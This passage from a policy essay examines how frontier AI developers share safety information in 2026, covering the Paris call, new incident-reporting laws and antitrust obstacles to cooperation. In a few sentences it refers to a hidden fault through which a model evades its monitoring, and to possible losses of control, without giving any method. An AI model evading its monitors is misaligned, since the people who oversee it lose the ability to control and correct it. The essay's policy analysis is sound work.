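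Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta's position is that individual companies should take responsibility for the safety of their own products, which is close to the separate-responsibility view. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use, argued that market forces would be enough, because a company will wait until it has something customers would appreciate. But the harm in July fell on Hugging Face, not on customers, and it came from a test of a model that nobody could yet buy.

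Governments and companies made the most explicit commitments on 9 November, when they signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers promised to tell the public about the known risks of their systems, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and build ways to shut them down.

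Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists ten companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands also signed. BetaKit reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is on the list. Leaders from Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), but their countries did not sign. The call remains open to others. Google's absence does not show that it opposes sharing, since it was planning SAFA at the time.

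Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. A company that signed and then did not disclose a serious incident would risk little more than its reputation.

The call describes protecting citizens, businesses and institutions as a collective responsibility, and BetaKit quotes the sentence "We all have a role in protecting our societies". This duty falls on everyone able to help, with tasks that vary by role. The companies that signed the call did not say that developers owe more because their racing adds to the danger. Meeting these commitments would still produce most of the warnings that the stronger duty requires, but a company that sees sharing as a contribution to the public good may feel free to stop when it becomes expensive.

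Governments have since moved towards making some disclosure compulsory. On 10 November, Australia announced a planned law that would require frontier developers to report incidents to the government quickly. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government called the disclosure of the Medicare incident inadequate and accepted 18 recommendations from a review of it. One was to explore protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Such protections could make companies less afraid that a prosecutor will quote their warnings in court, but the announcement did not limit how authorities may use the information in incident reports.

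On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released proposals to expand incident reporting and let the state order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026). US Representative Lori Trahan was also reworking a bill to expand incident reporting, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports.

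Reporting a finding to a government pools it only if officials pass it on to the developer's competitors. If officials did so quickly, developers would have less need for a private exchange of incident findings. They would still need a way to share tests and techniques, which these laws might not cover.

### Antitrust law

Some developers say that antitrust law makes cooperation risky. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, complains that the agencies offered no replacement. It welcomes their inquiry into new guidelines and asks that these cover AI safety. An article in Lawfare argues that the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter cautious companies from cooperating.

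Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in July 2026 to deal with this. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that it would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security. The bill's title reflects its sponsors' concern with Chinese espionage, but NDTV Profit reports that it also covers information about loss of control and cyber and biological threats.

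The protection is narrow. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would stay illegal, and companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. PolicyRisk explains that the exemption would work as a defence in court, so a company that was sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security. The bill would therefore reduce the legal doubt but not remove it.

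Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. At the start of December, lawmakers were still pressing for additions to the bill's final version.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption. In his view, companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption seem to be "moat digging", or protecting themselves from new competitors. The Justice Department was more welcoming but did not favour an exemption either. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety, and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who held the post under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption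 "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

Ferguson's charge is most persuasive against common standards. If three leading companies decide which models need expensive audits and who may carry them out, they can put smaller competitors at a disadvantage even if they mean well. 李's account of SAFA mentions a fear that developers of open-source models would struggle to take part in setting the rules. A joint slowdown could also protect the leaders' position, since nobody would be trying to overtake them.

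The charge fits warnings less well. A newcomer that learns about the hidden fault for free saves months of work and can compete more easily with the leaders. But members might share findings only among themselves and gain an advantage over everyone else. They could avoid this by sending incident findings to every developer whose models might have the fault, including developers outside the body. If a company could not keep the findings secure, members might reasonably withhold the details that would help an attacker.

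### Whether legal doubt is an excuse

Legal doubt excuses a developer from sharing some things more than others. An agreement to slow down restricts what competitors produce, so a company has good reason to want official approval before signing one. The Mondaq article adds that a statement from the authorities would not bind private parties, who could still sue. A company may therefore be acting reasonably if it refuses to join a slowdown until the law is clearer, though it can still slow down by itself.

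The company has a much weaker excuse for keeping quiet about the hidden fault. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Woodward referred to that statement when he discussed AI. A description of how a model evades its monitoring is much more like information about a cyber threat than like a price list. The company can also publish the warning, which requires no agreement with a competitor.

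Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that supports the Banks–Schiff bill, said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk "they lose the excuse for staying silent", according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). Companies have already lost most of that excuse for withholding incident findings. OpenAI can hardly use it, because Lehane said that the three companies do not need a waiver to coordinate on safety. Anthropic can use it slightly more, because Amodei asked for a narrow waiver in his September essay. But he asked for it so that developers could coordinate on safety standards, and a developer can warn others without doing that.

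Some arrangements, such as joint tests of unreleased models, fall between a simple warning and a joint slowdown, and their legality is less obvious. A developer that is unsure about such a plan can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. A developer that has never asked is partly responsible for its own uncertainty.
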